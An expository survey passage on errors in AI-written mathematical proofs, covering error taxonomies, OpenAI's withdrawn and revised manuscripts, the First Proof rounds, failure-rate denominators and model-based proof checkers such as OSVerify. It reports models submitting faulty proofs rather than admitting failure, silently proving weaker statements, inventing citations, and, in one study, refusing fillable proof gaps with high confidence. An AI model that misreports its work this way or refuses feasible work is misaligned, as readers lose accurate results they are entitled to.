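*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the errors models made a year earlier, on much easier problems. Its RFMDataset contains 200 proof problems: 52 at junior high school level, 88 at senior high school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Ten models each attempted every problem once. A language model judged the proofs and sorted the errors into ten types, with a further class for the rest. The table gives a shortened or adapted example of each type and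 the closest First Proof pattern.

| Error type | Example | Nearest First Proof pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a weaker statement | Showing that the terms of a series tend to 0 when the task is to show that the series converges | Silent change of problem |
| Over-generalization | Checking n = 1, 3 and 5, then declaring the claim true for all n | None |
| Invalid construction | Defining f(x) = 1/x for all real x, including 0 | None |
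| Wrong division into cases | Treating a function as always positive, always zero or always negative | None |
| Circular reasoning | Proving that A implies B with a premise that already contains B | Unproved premise |
| Logic violation | Concluding from 1 < 2 and 0 < 5 that 1 − 0 < 2 − 5 | None |
| Hidden assumption | Differentiating a function known only to be continuous | Unproved premise |
| Boundary neglect | Calling √x differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1 without checking 0 | None |
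| Vague argument | "The series obviously converges because the terms get smaller" | Unproved premise |
| Incomplete proof | Stating the induction hypothesis but never deriving the next case | Local arguments that do not fit together, in part |

Half of the error types in the table are elementary and have no counterpart in the First Proof taxonomy. Conversely, the table has no row for invented citations, presumably because school problems rarely require citing literature. The errors found in a study therefore depend a good deal on its problems.

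The best model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a fully correct proof for only 59.5% of the problems, and eight of the ten models stayed below 40%. Undergraduate problems were not consistently harder for the models than school problems. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved 31% of the junior high school problems and 38% of the undergraduate ones. Guo and colleagues report that the models often made faulty individual steps, relied on premises that did not exist, and left proofs incomplete. Asking a model to watch out for particular types of error did not solve the problem.

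The judge was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it graded its own proofs along with everyone else's. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample. Where they differed, the judge tended to be too strict, for instance marking a proof as incomplete because it used a correct but unfamiliar theorem. The study may therefore overstate how many proofs were incomplete.

The scores are also out of date. The conference version appeared in July 2026, but the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Even within the study, DeepSeek-R1 improved from solving 14% of the problems in its January 2025 version to 37% in its May version. Models that prove open conjectures rarely divide a function into cases wrongly. The faults still relevant are those that also occur in research papers, such as hidden assumptions and weaker statements.

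Two other studies looked at whether models can tell when they have failed. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that models tended to hand in a faulty proof instead of admitting they could not solve the problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the opposite fault in two DeepSeek models. The models had to fill 200 gaps in proofs or say that a gap could not be filled. Only seven gaps were impossible to fill, but the two models gave up on 156 and 157 of the 200, with high stated confidence. Their explanations often cited the complexity of the problem, which does not show that a gap is impossible to fill.

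### A wrong sign and three withdrawn manuscripts

On 7 October 2026, one day after releasing its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two used. The file names show that one of the three was about the "algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds".

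An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional analogue of an elliptic curve, and Weil classes are certain algebraic objects that describe its shape. The question is whether these classes come from subspaces defined by polynomial equations, as the Hodge conjecture predicts.

Signs matter in geometry because many theorems apply only when some quantity is positive. The Miyaoka–Mori criterion, which Pharos re-proved, requires −K_X · C to be positive. If an author calculates this number as 2 when it is really −2, the criterion does not apply, and every later step that relies on the resulting rational curve is unsupported. Correcting the sign would not repair the proof. The author would need to obtain the curve another way or find a proof that doesn't need it.

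The two dependent manuscripts failed because they used a construction whose justification no longer held, and they would have failed even without mistakes of their own. Similarly, a false fact in Danus's graph invalidates every fact that relies on it. The theorems in the withdrawn manuscripts may still be true, but those manuscripts no longer prove them.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, lists repairs to proofs, corrections to the statements of results, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and the correction of an outdated citation. The faults ranged from a harmless slip to errors that could have misled readers about what a paper proves. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. By that rule, the sign error was irreparable, unlike the faults in the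 14 revised manuscripts.

### A reversed condition in a printed lemma

A mistake of similar size had much milder consequences in OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. Chapter 6 is about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players, who cannot communicate but may share an entangled quantum state. The players win if their answers satisfy a fixed rule. Suppose they can win a game G with probability at most 1 − ε. The problem is to determine how likely they are to win all n copies of G when they play them at once.

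The obvious guess is (1 − ε)ⁿ, but it can be wrong. Each player sees all n questions before answering, so the answers in one copy can depend on the questions in another. The chapter proves that the probability nevertheless shrinks exponentially. It is at most

exp(−c · ε¹³ · n / (ε + log(|A||B|))),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of possible answers for the two players and c is a positive constant that is the same for all games.

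The proof is by contradiction. Assume that some strategy wins all n copies with probability above this bound. Lemma 3.1 then gives a small "core" of copies such that players who win every copy in the core are very likely to win a randomly chosen copy outside it. The rest of the proof turns this into a strategy for a single copy that wins with probability above 1 − ε, which is impossible.

An audit in August 2026 found a reversed condition in this lemma. The direction of a condition is crucial here, as one can see from a closely related lemma in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026). Let p be the probability of winning every copy, and let δ be the failure rate one is willing to tolerate. Such a lemma builds the core S step by step:

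1. Start with an empty core.
2. Look for a copy that the players win with probability below 1 − δ, given that they win every copy in S. If there is one, add it to S.
3. Repeat until no such copy remains.

Each addition multiplies the probability of winning the whole core by a factor below 1 − δ. But that probability can never fall below p, because winning everything includes winning the core. The procedure therefore stops after at most

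log(1/p) / (−log(1 − δ))

additions, and by then the players win every copy with probability at least 1 − δ, given that they win the core. With p = 1/1000 and δ = 0.1, the core contains at most 65 copies, even if there are a million copies in total.

If the test in step 2 is reversed, so that the procedure adds copies that the players win with probability *at least* 1 − δ, the argument fails. For example, suppose δ = 0.1 and the players use a strategy that wins all copies with probability one half and otherwise loses all of them. The correct procedure adds one copy to the core, and once the players have won that copy, they are certain to win the rest. The reversed procedure finds no copy with a winning probability of 0.9 or more, so it stops with an empty core. The players then win each copy with probability only one half, and the required contradiction does not follow.

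Restoring the correct inequality turns this argument into a standard, valid proof. A reversal of this kind makes the printed text false, but it is still a slip as long as the later steps use the lemma in its correct form. In the October withdrawals, by contrast, correcting the sign left the argument without support.

The theorem also has separate support. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The prose and the code are therefore separate documents, and one can contain a mistake even if the other is correct. Most people who build on a theorem read the prose. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) already cites the chapter, and anyone who borrows a lemma from the chapter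 needs the printed version to be right.

### Old results announced as new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had found existing proofs rather than produced new ones.

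The mathematics was correct, but the people who announced the result mistook a label on a website for a statement about the whole literature. Finding ten forgotten solutions is still useful, and mathematicians including Terence Tao stressed the usefulness of AI when they discussed the episode.

A harder case arises when a model writes a proof and nobody realizes that a similar one exists. Some of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 already had solutions in print. The text of a proof seldom shows whether the model saw a published argument in training or found the same argument independently. A mathematician can usually say which papers they had read, but a language model comes with no record of its training data that a reader could consult.

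A paper can also overstate its novelty when its theorem is new. Tokenfeed's *An AI disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* notes that, in contrast to the earlier episode, several mathematicians had reviewed and supported OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture by the time the company announced it in May 2026. But Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who commented on the result, wrote that the paper did not properly reference a history of closely related ideas in the literature. A reader quotes her comment in the discussion under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The review had established that the proof was correct, but inadequate references can still mislead readers about where its ideas came from.

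### Which of these errors are peculiar to machines

People make most of these errors too. They drop signs, apply theorems to cases the theorems don't cover, and fail to check that the local pieces of a proof fit together. Kempe and Wiles both made serious errors, and mathematicians regularly rediscover results that others have published. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls the October withdrawals and repairs "normal in frontier math", which seems right for the kinds of error involved. It is harder to say whether machines make them in the same proportions as people, because neither the First Proof taxonomy nor the RFMDataset study includes a comparable set of faulty human proofs.

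Invented citations are the clearest difference between machine and human errors. A mathematician may misremember a theorem or attribute it to the wrong person, but an honest one hardly ever makes up a paper, including its authors and title.

Mathematicians also often slip unproved premises into their papers, but their wording is usually some evidence that the premise is true. A specialist who calls a result standard has probably seen it in several places and would be embarrassed if it were false. Referees rely on this when they skip the plausible parts. In the answer to Hairer's question, the false claim was in the sort of sentence that an experienced referee might skip. A reader of a machine-written proof therefore has reason to check the background claims first, nearly the opposite of the usual strategy.

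People sometimes overstate their results, much as models silently change the problem. But a mathematician who can prove only an easier version has good reason to say so, because partial results are often publishable and colleagues will soon notice the difference. When a model has to return a complete proof, an honest partial answer may count as a failure. This could partly explain the pattern, although the post-mortems record only what the models wrote, not why.

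Errors can also spread faster. Mathematicians usually build on a colleague's theorem months or years after it appears, and they may notice a mistake while using it. OpenAI released the manuscript with the wrong sign together with two others that depended on it, before any outsider could have tried to use the construction. But the correction took one day, whereas Kempe's error stood for eleven years.

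## How often the proofs are wrong

Failure rates for machine-written proofs from 2026 range from 0.4%, based on OpenAI's three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts, to 97% on a set of hard Erdős problems. Much of this gap arises because the rates count different things and use different denominators.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 open problems. The model reports finding no proof for 800 of them and writes proofs for the other 200, half of which are invalid. The company checks these proofs and rejects most of the invalid ones and some of the valid ones. It releases the remaining 80, of which 8 are invalid. Over the next month, outside experts read 20 of the 80 closely and find 2 invalid ones.

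| What one divides by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 900 of 1,000 without a valid proof | 90% |
| Proofs produced | 100 of 200 invalid | 50% |
| Proofs released | 8 of 80 invalid | 10% |
| Proofs released, counting only known errors | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |
| Proofs examined | 2 of 20 invalid | 10% |

The 90% matters to someone deciding whether the model is worth running, the 50% to whoever sorts the raw output, and the 10% to readers of the released papers. The 2.5% depends on how many of the papers experts have read as well as on how many errors there are, so it will rise as they read more. The error rate among examined proofs equals the true rate among released ones here only because the 20 papers happened to be typical. If the experts had started with the most doubtful-looking papers, they would probably have found a higher rate.

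Real projects show the same spread. *Bolzano* solved 90 problems, which is 5.6% of the 1,600 it attempted but 36% of the 250 outputs it flagged as promising.

Reports of solved problems often omit how many problems the model tried. OpenAI called its ten results of August 2026 "a selection". *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve. Even if all ten proofs are correct, readers can't tell whether the model solved half of the problems it tried or one in a hundred.

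### Three rounds of First Proof

The First Proof experiment uses ten problems chosen in advance by its organizers, so its results have a fixed denominator. The problems come from mathematicians who have proofs but have not published them, so a model cannot look up the answer. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, restricts the test to the last stage of research, when the question and the framework for answering it are already clear.

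The February 2026 round produced only rough scores. Anyone could take part, and the organizers did not grade the answers. According to Liu, experts judged about five of the ten proofs from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia. OpenAI at first believed its answer to the second problem was also correct, but later judged it incorrect. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some answers were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the mathematicians guiding the models had contributed.

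For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the 39 answers, with two or three referees for each answer. The referees saw animal names in place of the systems' names.

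The editors used the referees' reports to give each answer one of four ratings. An "essentially flawless" proof had only stylistic problems. "Minor revisions" meant a few errors that were easy to correct, and "major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to repair. The editors rejected an answer if its strategy was not clearly salvageable. In doubtful cases, an error counted as minor if the referee decided that a competent specialist could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

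| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |
| All systems | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 |

Overall, 22 of the 39 answers (56%) failed. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, but this does not mean that a user consulting all four would succeed 70% of the time, because the user would first have to work out which of the conflicting answers to believe.

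Five of the 19 rejected answers contained at least some acknowledgment that they were incomplete. One made real progress on a problem in metric geometry and included a clear statement that the main result was unproved. Half of the other 34 answers passed.

The other failures would have been much harder for a reader to detect. On the same geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. In another answer, about a randomly perturbed heat equation, the model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that exceptional set. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding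 the error, so less specialized graders might have passed the answer.

An answer could pass without being fit to publish. The organizers told referees not to rate a comprehensible and correct proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. One passing answer followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in places line by line, down to the labels in the argument. The editors thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected a paper that did this.

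The 56% also applies only to problems that several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and weaker settings of GPT-5.5, had already failed to solve. The organizers had the contributors try their problems on these models before choosing the ten, and dropped two other problems that followed too easily from the literature. An average lemma from a research paper would presumably have been easier. Momus also had technical faults during the run, which partly explain its nine rejections.

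The ProofCouncil system produced nothing for the sixth problem because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. *ProofCouncil* therefore excludes that problem and reports six passes out of nine, against four for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ChatGPT had passed the sixth problem, so the scores over all ten are six and five, and the exclusion doubles ProofCouncil's lead from one problem to two. The exclusion is defensible, since the organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem too.

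The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports how many each system passed.

- ProofCouncil: 9
- GPT-6 Astra: 7
- MerLean: 4
- Siege: 3
- Humanize: 0

Referees now scored each answer between −1 and 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Declining to answer scored zero, so a system could do better by declining than by submitting a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems. Three of its five submitted proofs counted as correct, a success rate of 60% on submissions and 30% on all the problems. The same paper tests another system, Ansatz, on the ten problems, but a language model graded the results by comparing statements with the published answers, a method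 that cannot detect an invalid proof of a true statement.

ProofCouncil rose from six passes to nine across the rounds, but the problems and the scoring both changed, and ten problems is a small sample. A system with a true success rate of 70% would score between five and nine out of ten about 92% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since newer models have also done much better elsewhere, but First Proof's results are not enough to establish its size.

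### Open problems by the hundred

Larger studies use open problems. In February 2026, Aletheia went through 700 problems listed as open in Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the project resolved the status of 13 of them. Five had seemingly new solutions, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Liu credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions.

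The 13 problems are 1.9% of the total, and the five new solutions are 0.7%. Neither is a useful success rate, because the 700 problems vary widely in difficulty. An "open" label in the database means only that Bloom knew of no solution, so the list mixes famous conjectures with questions that hardly anyone has tried. The remaining 687 problems do not give an error rate either, because each may have led to a wrong proof or to no proof.

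Adamczewski and Bloom controlled for difficulty and budget in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom selected 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write their solutions in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. Even the best model therefore failed on 97% of the problems. But a solution counted only if it passed a formal check, so a wrong proof could not raise the score as long as the formal statements were right. A model can fail on nearly every problem and still give its users almost no wrong proofs if a reliable check filters its output.

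Erdős problems are also unusual because many people have looked at them. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary conjectures. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints on arXiv and used language models to filter out those already settled, which left 1,924. They then randomly chose 200 of the papers these came from and took one conjecture from each. Three GPT models worked through the sample in turn, each receiving only the conjectures the previous one had left unresolved.

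| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

In total, the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, at a median cost of less than two dollars per conjecture in each pass. The first prompt allowed "unresolved" as an answer and stated that a claimed proof with a gap was far worse, so the 125 proposals are more informative than answers from a model told to produce a proof.

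But no expert graded these answers. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed. The true error rate may differ from 16%, because the reviewer may miss the same kinds of errors that the original model makes. If it accepted every valid answer but caught only half of the invalid ones, 32% of the answers would be invalid. If it wrongly rejected some valid answers, the share could also be lower than 16%. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates of newly solved problems.

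Even a valid answer may be worth little. Some of the counterexamples were as simple as a graph with one vertex or the group with one element, which whoever posed the conjecture almost certainly meant to exclude. In several cases the model's output included a note that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and a suggestion for amending the wording. A reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes as ones a specialist would routinely try. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, although three of these contained an independent argument. An author who forgot to exclude a trivial case would still benefit from hearing about it, but counting such cases as solved conjectures inflates the success rate.

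The unresolved answers pose a similar problem. In each pass, half of them contained at least five lemmas or theorems with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues write that these answers seemed close to a solution. In one case, the model reported in the third pass that the central inequality of the previous attempt was false. Nobody has checked how many of the other partial results hold.

### Repeated attempts in MILLENNIUM-BENCH

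A single attempt may fail by bad luck, so some studies repeat each problem many times. *Where Deduction Breaks Down* introduces MILLENNIUM-BENCH, a set of research-level problems from nine fields. Five frontier models each attempted every problem 100 times. No model scored above 24% on pass@1, the probability that one attempt succeeds, or above 39% on pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

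These two numbers also show how evenly the failures were spread. If every attempt at every problem had a 24% chance of success, then three attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.76³ ≈ 56%.

If the model instead solved only the same 24% of the problems every time, pass@3 would stay at 24%. The actual maximum of 39% is between the two. The models tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so running them again helps less than one might hope. A user who runs a model three times also has to recognize which proof, if any, is valid.

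The experts who examined the failures found invented citations, as in First Proof, and "framework hallucination", in which a model reasons coherently within a theory that does not apply to the problem. Pass rates for five models are not enough to establish the study's conclusion that current models have fundamental limitations in deductive reasoning, and the later successes on famous open problems are evidence against it.

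### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In its October 2026 release, OpenAI reported giving its internal model about 4,000 problems and sorting the 722 resulting manuscripts into 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on 9.3% of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted.

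Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a success rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate depends on which problems the company chose and how long the model worked on each, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026), nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average. More time might have raised the rate. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have little evidence of how it failed on the other 3,600 or so problems.

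Readers could accept a low success rate if the released proofs were reliable. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Liu says that nobody had verified about half of the results at release. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code could have issues, and promised to fix them quickly. Lean code also can't verify a paper's main theorem if it omits that theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

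OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) over the sign error and revised another fourteen within days, bringing the total to 2.4%. These percentages include only the errors that people happened to find, but they are based on all 722 manuscripts, most of which no outsider had had time to read closely. Nobody can calculate the rate among examined manuscripts because nobody knows how many were examined. If careful readers had got through 100 by then, including all seventeen faulty ones, 3% of the examined manuscripts would have been withdrawn and 17% either withdrawn or revised.

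Later checks suggest that more faults remain. A verification agent found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints for which Liu reports results, but those are not a random sample either.

Another problem with counting papers is that the manuscripts depend on one another, so a single mistake can make several of them faulty. The three withdrawals came from one mistake. The model's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. The problem asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Four other manuscripts cite the one on the zeros of the zeta function. That one has a Lean proof, but a fatal error in an unformalized result with as many dependents could invalidate several papers at once.

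### Results that newer models have overtaken

Most of these success rates are already out of date. In June 2026, Nature reported that the AI models in First Proof's second round "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". Four months later, ProofCouncil passed on nine of ten problems in the third round. GPT-6 Astra, used by itself, passed on seven, compared with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. Aletheia's February result is little guide to how a current model would do on the same 700 problems. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve anything in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a study that predates both OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

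The share of wrong proofs may stay the same as models get stronger, because people give them harder problems. A model can also have a lower error rate without solving anything new if it admits failure more often. Siege's five refusals in the third round are an example of behaviour that would have this effect.

### A human baseline and a random audit

No study has measured how often comparable papers by humans are wrong. Leech and colleagues give no figure to back their view that repairs like OpenAI's are normal. Lecat's catalogue lists mistakes without the total number of papers, so it can't give an error rate. Greiffenhagen's editors were only giving their impression when they called serious errors rare.

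First Proof came close to comparing human and machine proofs. In the second round, one expert refereed each human solution for clarity and correctness, and some contributors revised their proofs in response. But the organizers did not grade the human solutions the way they graded the machине solutions. A fair test would give the same referees human and machine proofs of similar theorems without revealing which was which. The human proofs would have to be first drafts, because colleagues and referees have already helped correct published papers.

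Nobody has published a random audit of released machine proofs either. Someone independent of OpenAI could pick 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random and have two specialists read each one in full. If they found no fatal errors, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the manuscripts contained a fatal error that such readers would catch. If they found fatal errors in three manuscripts, the estimate would be 5%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 14%. OpenAI has promised to keep all earlier versions public, so the specialists could grade the manuscripts as first released.

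The obstacle is the amount of reading. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, so 120 reports would take roughly 1,000 to 1,200 hours. That is probably an underestimate, because ordinary referees skip what looks plausible and these referees could not. The manuscript on the zeta function alone is 199 pages long.

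## Checking proofs with other models

A language model can review a long paper in a few hours, so it could do reading that specialists have no time for. Liu, who helped develop the checker OSVerify, says a typical review takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance. Such checkers read informal proofs and give an opinion, but they can accept bad proofs and reject good ones. How much expert time they save depends on how many of each they reject.

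### One verdict or many

The simplest method is to give a model the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is valid. The answer can change from one run to the next because the model samples its tokens at random. A yes or no also doesn't show how close the decision was.

Voting uses this randomness. A user asks the same model to check a proof, say, 16 times and rejects the proof if the number of "reject" votes reaches a set threshold. A threshold of one vote catches many bad proofs but also discards many good ones, while a threshold of 16 keeps nearly all the good proofs but lets more bad ones through.

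Extra votes cannot correct a model's systematic errors. Suppose a model rejects an invalid proof in 30% of runs and a valid but unusual proof in 40%. More votes will measure these percentages more precisely, but any threshold that rejects the invalid proof will also reject the valid one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found this limit with research-level proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. When gpt-oss-120b was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, it caught 35.6% of the invalid ones with either 16 or 64 votes.

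### The cost in expert time

Two rates describe any checker of this kind. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. A checker that rejects everything has a TNR of 100%, but its FNR is also 100%, so it is useless. Its overall accuracy would not show this, because it would be 95% if only 5% of the candidates were valid.

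Nie and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the FNR, since a discarded valid proof may be a lost discovery, and look for the highest TNR below that ceiling. They then work out how many proofs an expert has to review for each valid proof that the checker keeps. Let p be the share of valid proofs among the candidates. The checker passes a share p(1 − FNR) of all candidates that are valid and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are invalid. The expert reads everything that passes, so the number of reviews per valid proof kept is

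[p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)] / [p(1 − FNR)] = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 stands for reading the valid proof itself, and the fraction counts the invalid proofs that the expert reads along the way.

Suppose a system produces 2,000 candidate proofs of which 100 are valid, so that p = 5%. The table uses the TNRs that Nie and colleagues measured on research-level proofs, with an FNR of 5% for both filters.

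| Filter | TNR | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Reviews per valid proof kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 95 | 1,218 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 95 | 798 | 9.4 |

OSVerify cuts the expert's reading by more than half but also rejects five valid proofs. The saving is smaller when more of the candidates are valid. If half were valid, the expert would need 2 reviews per valid proof without a filter and about 1.4 with OSVerify.

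### Proposing errors and confirming them

OSVerify divides the work between an agent that looks for errors and an agent that decides whether they are real.

1. A model cuts the proof in two at a natural boundary and then cuts each half again, unless a piece is already too small to divide. This gives up to seven passages to examine: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.
2. For each passage, the proposer receives the problem, the complete proof and the passage to concentrate on. It lists possible errors, quotes the text at fault and explains how each error would damage the proof. Its instructions tell it to ignore omissions that a competent reader could fill by standard methods.
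3. The validator takes one proposed error at a time, again with the full problem and proof. It labels the error as not real, as minor if it is real but does not invalidate the proof, or as substantial if it does. It judges each error 16 times.
4. The score of a proof is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches the threshold.

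The faulty proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, which uses N = 4p₁⋯pₖ + 1, illustrates the three labels. A proposer might report that a prime on the list could divide N. This error is not real, because N leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list. The proposer might report that the proof does not explain why the prime factors of N are odd. This omission is real but minor, since N is plainly odd. Or it might report that N need not have a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, as 21 = 3 × 7 shows. This error is substantial, and one such error is enough to reject the proof.

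The design rests on the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one, because it requires checking a single claim rather than searching the whole proof. The proposer can flag any doubtful step because the validator removes false alarms. Nie and colleagues tested this idea by having gpt-oss-120b score both whole proofs and single proposed errors. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. But the labels for the proposed errors came from GPT-6 Astra, not from human experts, so part of the difference may reflect agreement between two OpenAI models.

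### Three benchmarks and two weak models

Nie and colleagues compared the three methods on three collections of proofs:

- Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates. Fifty are valid and 58 are invalid.
- Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions that models wrote to difficult competition problems. Only 37 are valid.
- FirstProof-Eval contains 94 answers to the twenty problems of the first two First Proof rounds, 35 valid and 59 invalid.

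The study was meant to imitate research in which the problem is beyond the checker's own ability. The best current models can solve many of these problems, so the checkers ran on gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, two models well behind the frontier. The checkers had no reference solutions and no access to Lean. The table gives the TNR in percent with the FNR capped at 5%.

| Model | Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
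|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | One verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Voting, 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5-mini | One verdict | 0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| gpt-5-mini | Voting, 16 votes | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| gpt-5-mini | OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

The zeros arise because a single verdict has no threshold to adjust. If a judge wrongly rejects more than 5% of the valid proofs, the only way to stay within the limit is to pass every proof.

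OSVerify leads voting in every column, and it also led when both methods used the same amount of computation. But its developers ran these tests themselves and chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for scoring. For the Putnam problems, they added a fairer test, in which they set the thresholds with 100 other valid solutions. In that test, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of either.

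They report no such test for FirstProof-Eval, the collection closest to research. With 35 valid proofs, a 5% limit allows one wrong rejection, and that result is compatible with a true FNR of up to about 15%. The 9.4 reviews per valid proof is therefore a rough estimate.

The Putnam100 scores may also overstate the checkers' accuracy. All the valid solutions in that set are official ones and all the invalid ones came from models, so a checker could raise its score by recognizing machine-written text. Training the validator, partly on Putnam solutions, raised its TNR by 19 percentage points on Putnam100 but only by 4 on FirstProof-Eval. This difference is consistent with the validator learning to recognize machine writing, although research proofs may simply be harder to judge.

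The confirmation step seems to matter more than the method of finding errors. Nie and colleagues also attached their validator to other checkers, including pseudo-formalization, which breaks a proof into self-contained blocks. On Hard2Verify, pseudo-formalization reached a TNR of 89.6% with voting and 94.4% with the validator in place of voting, compared with 84.7% for OSVerify.

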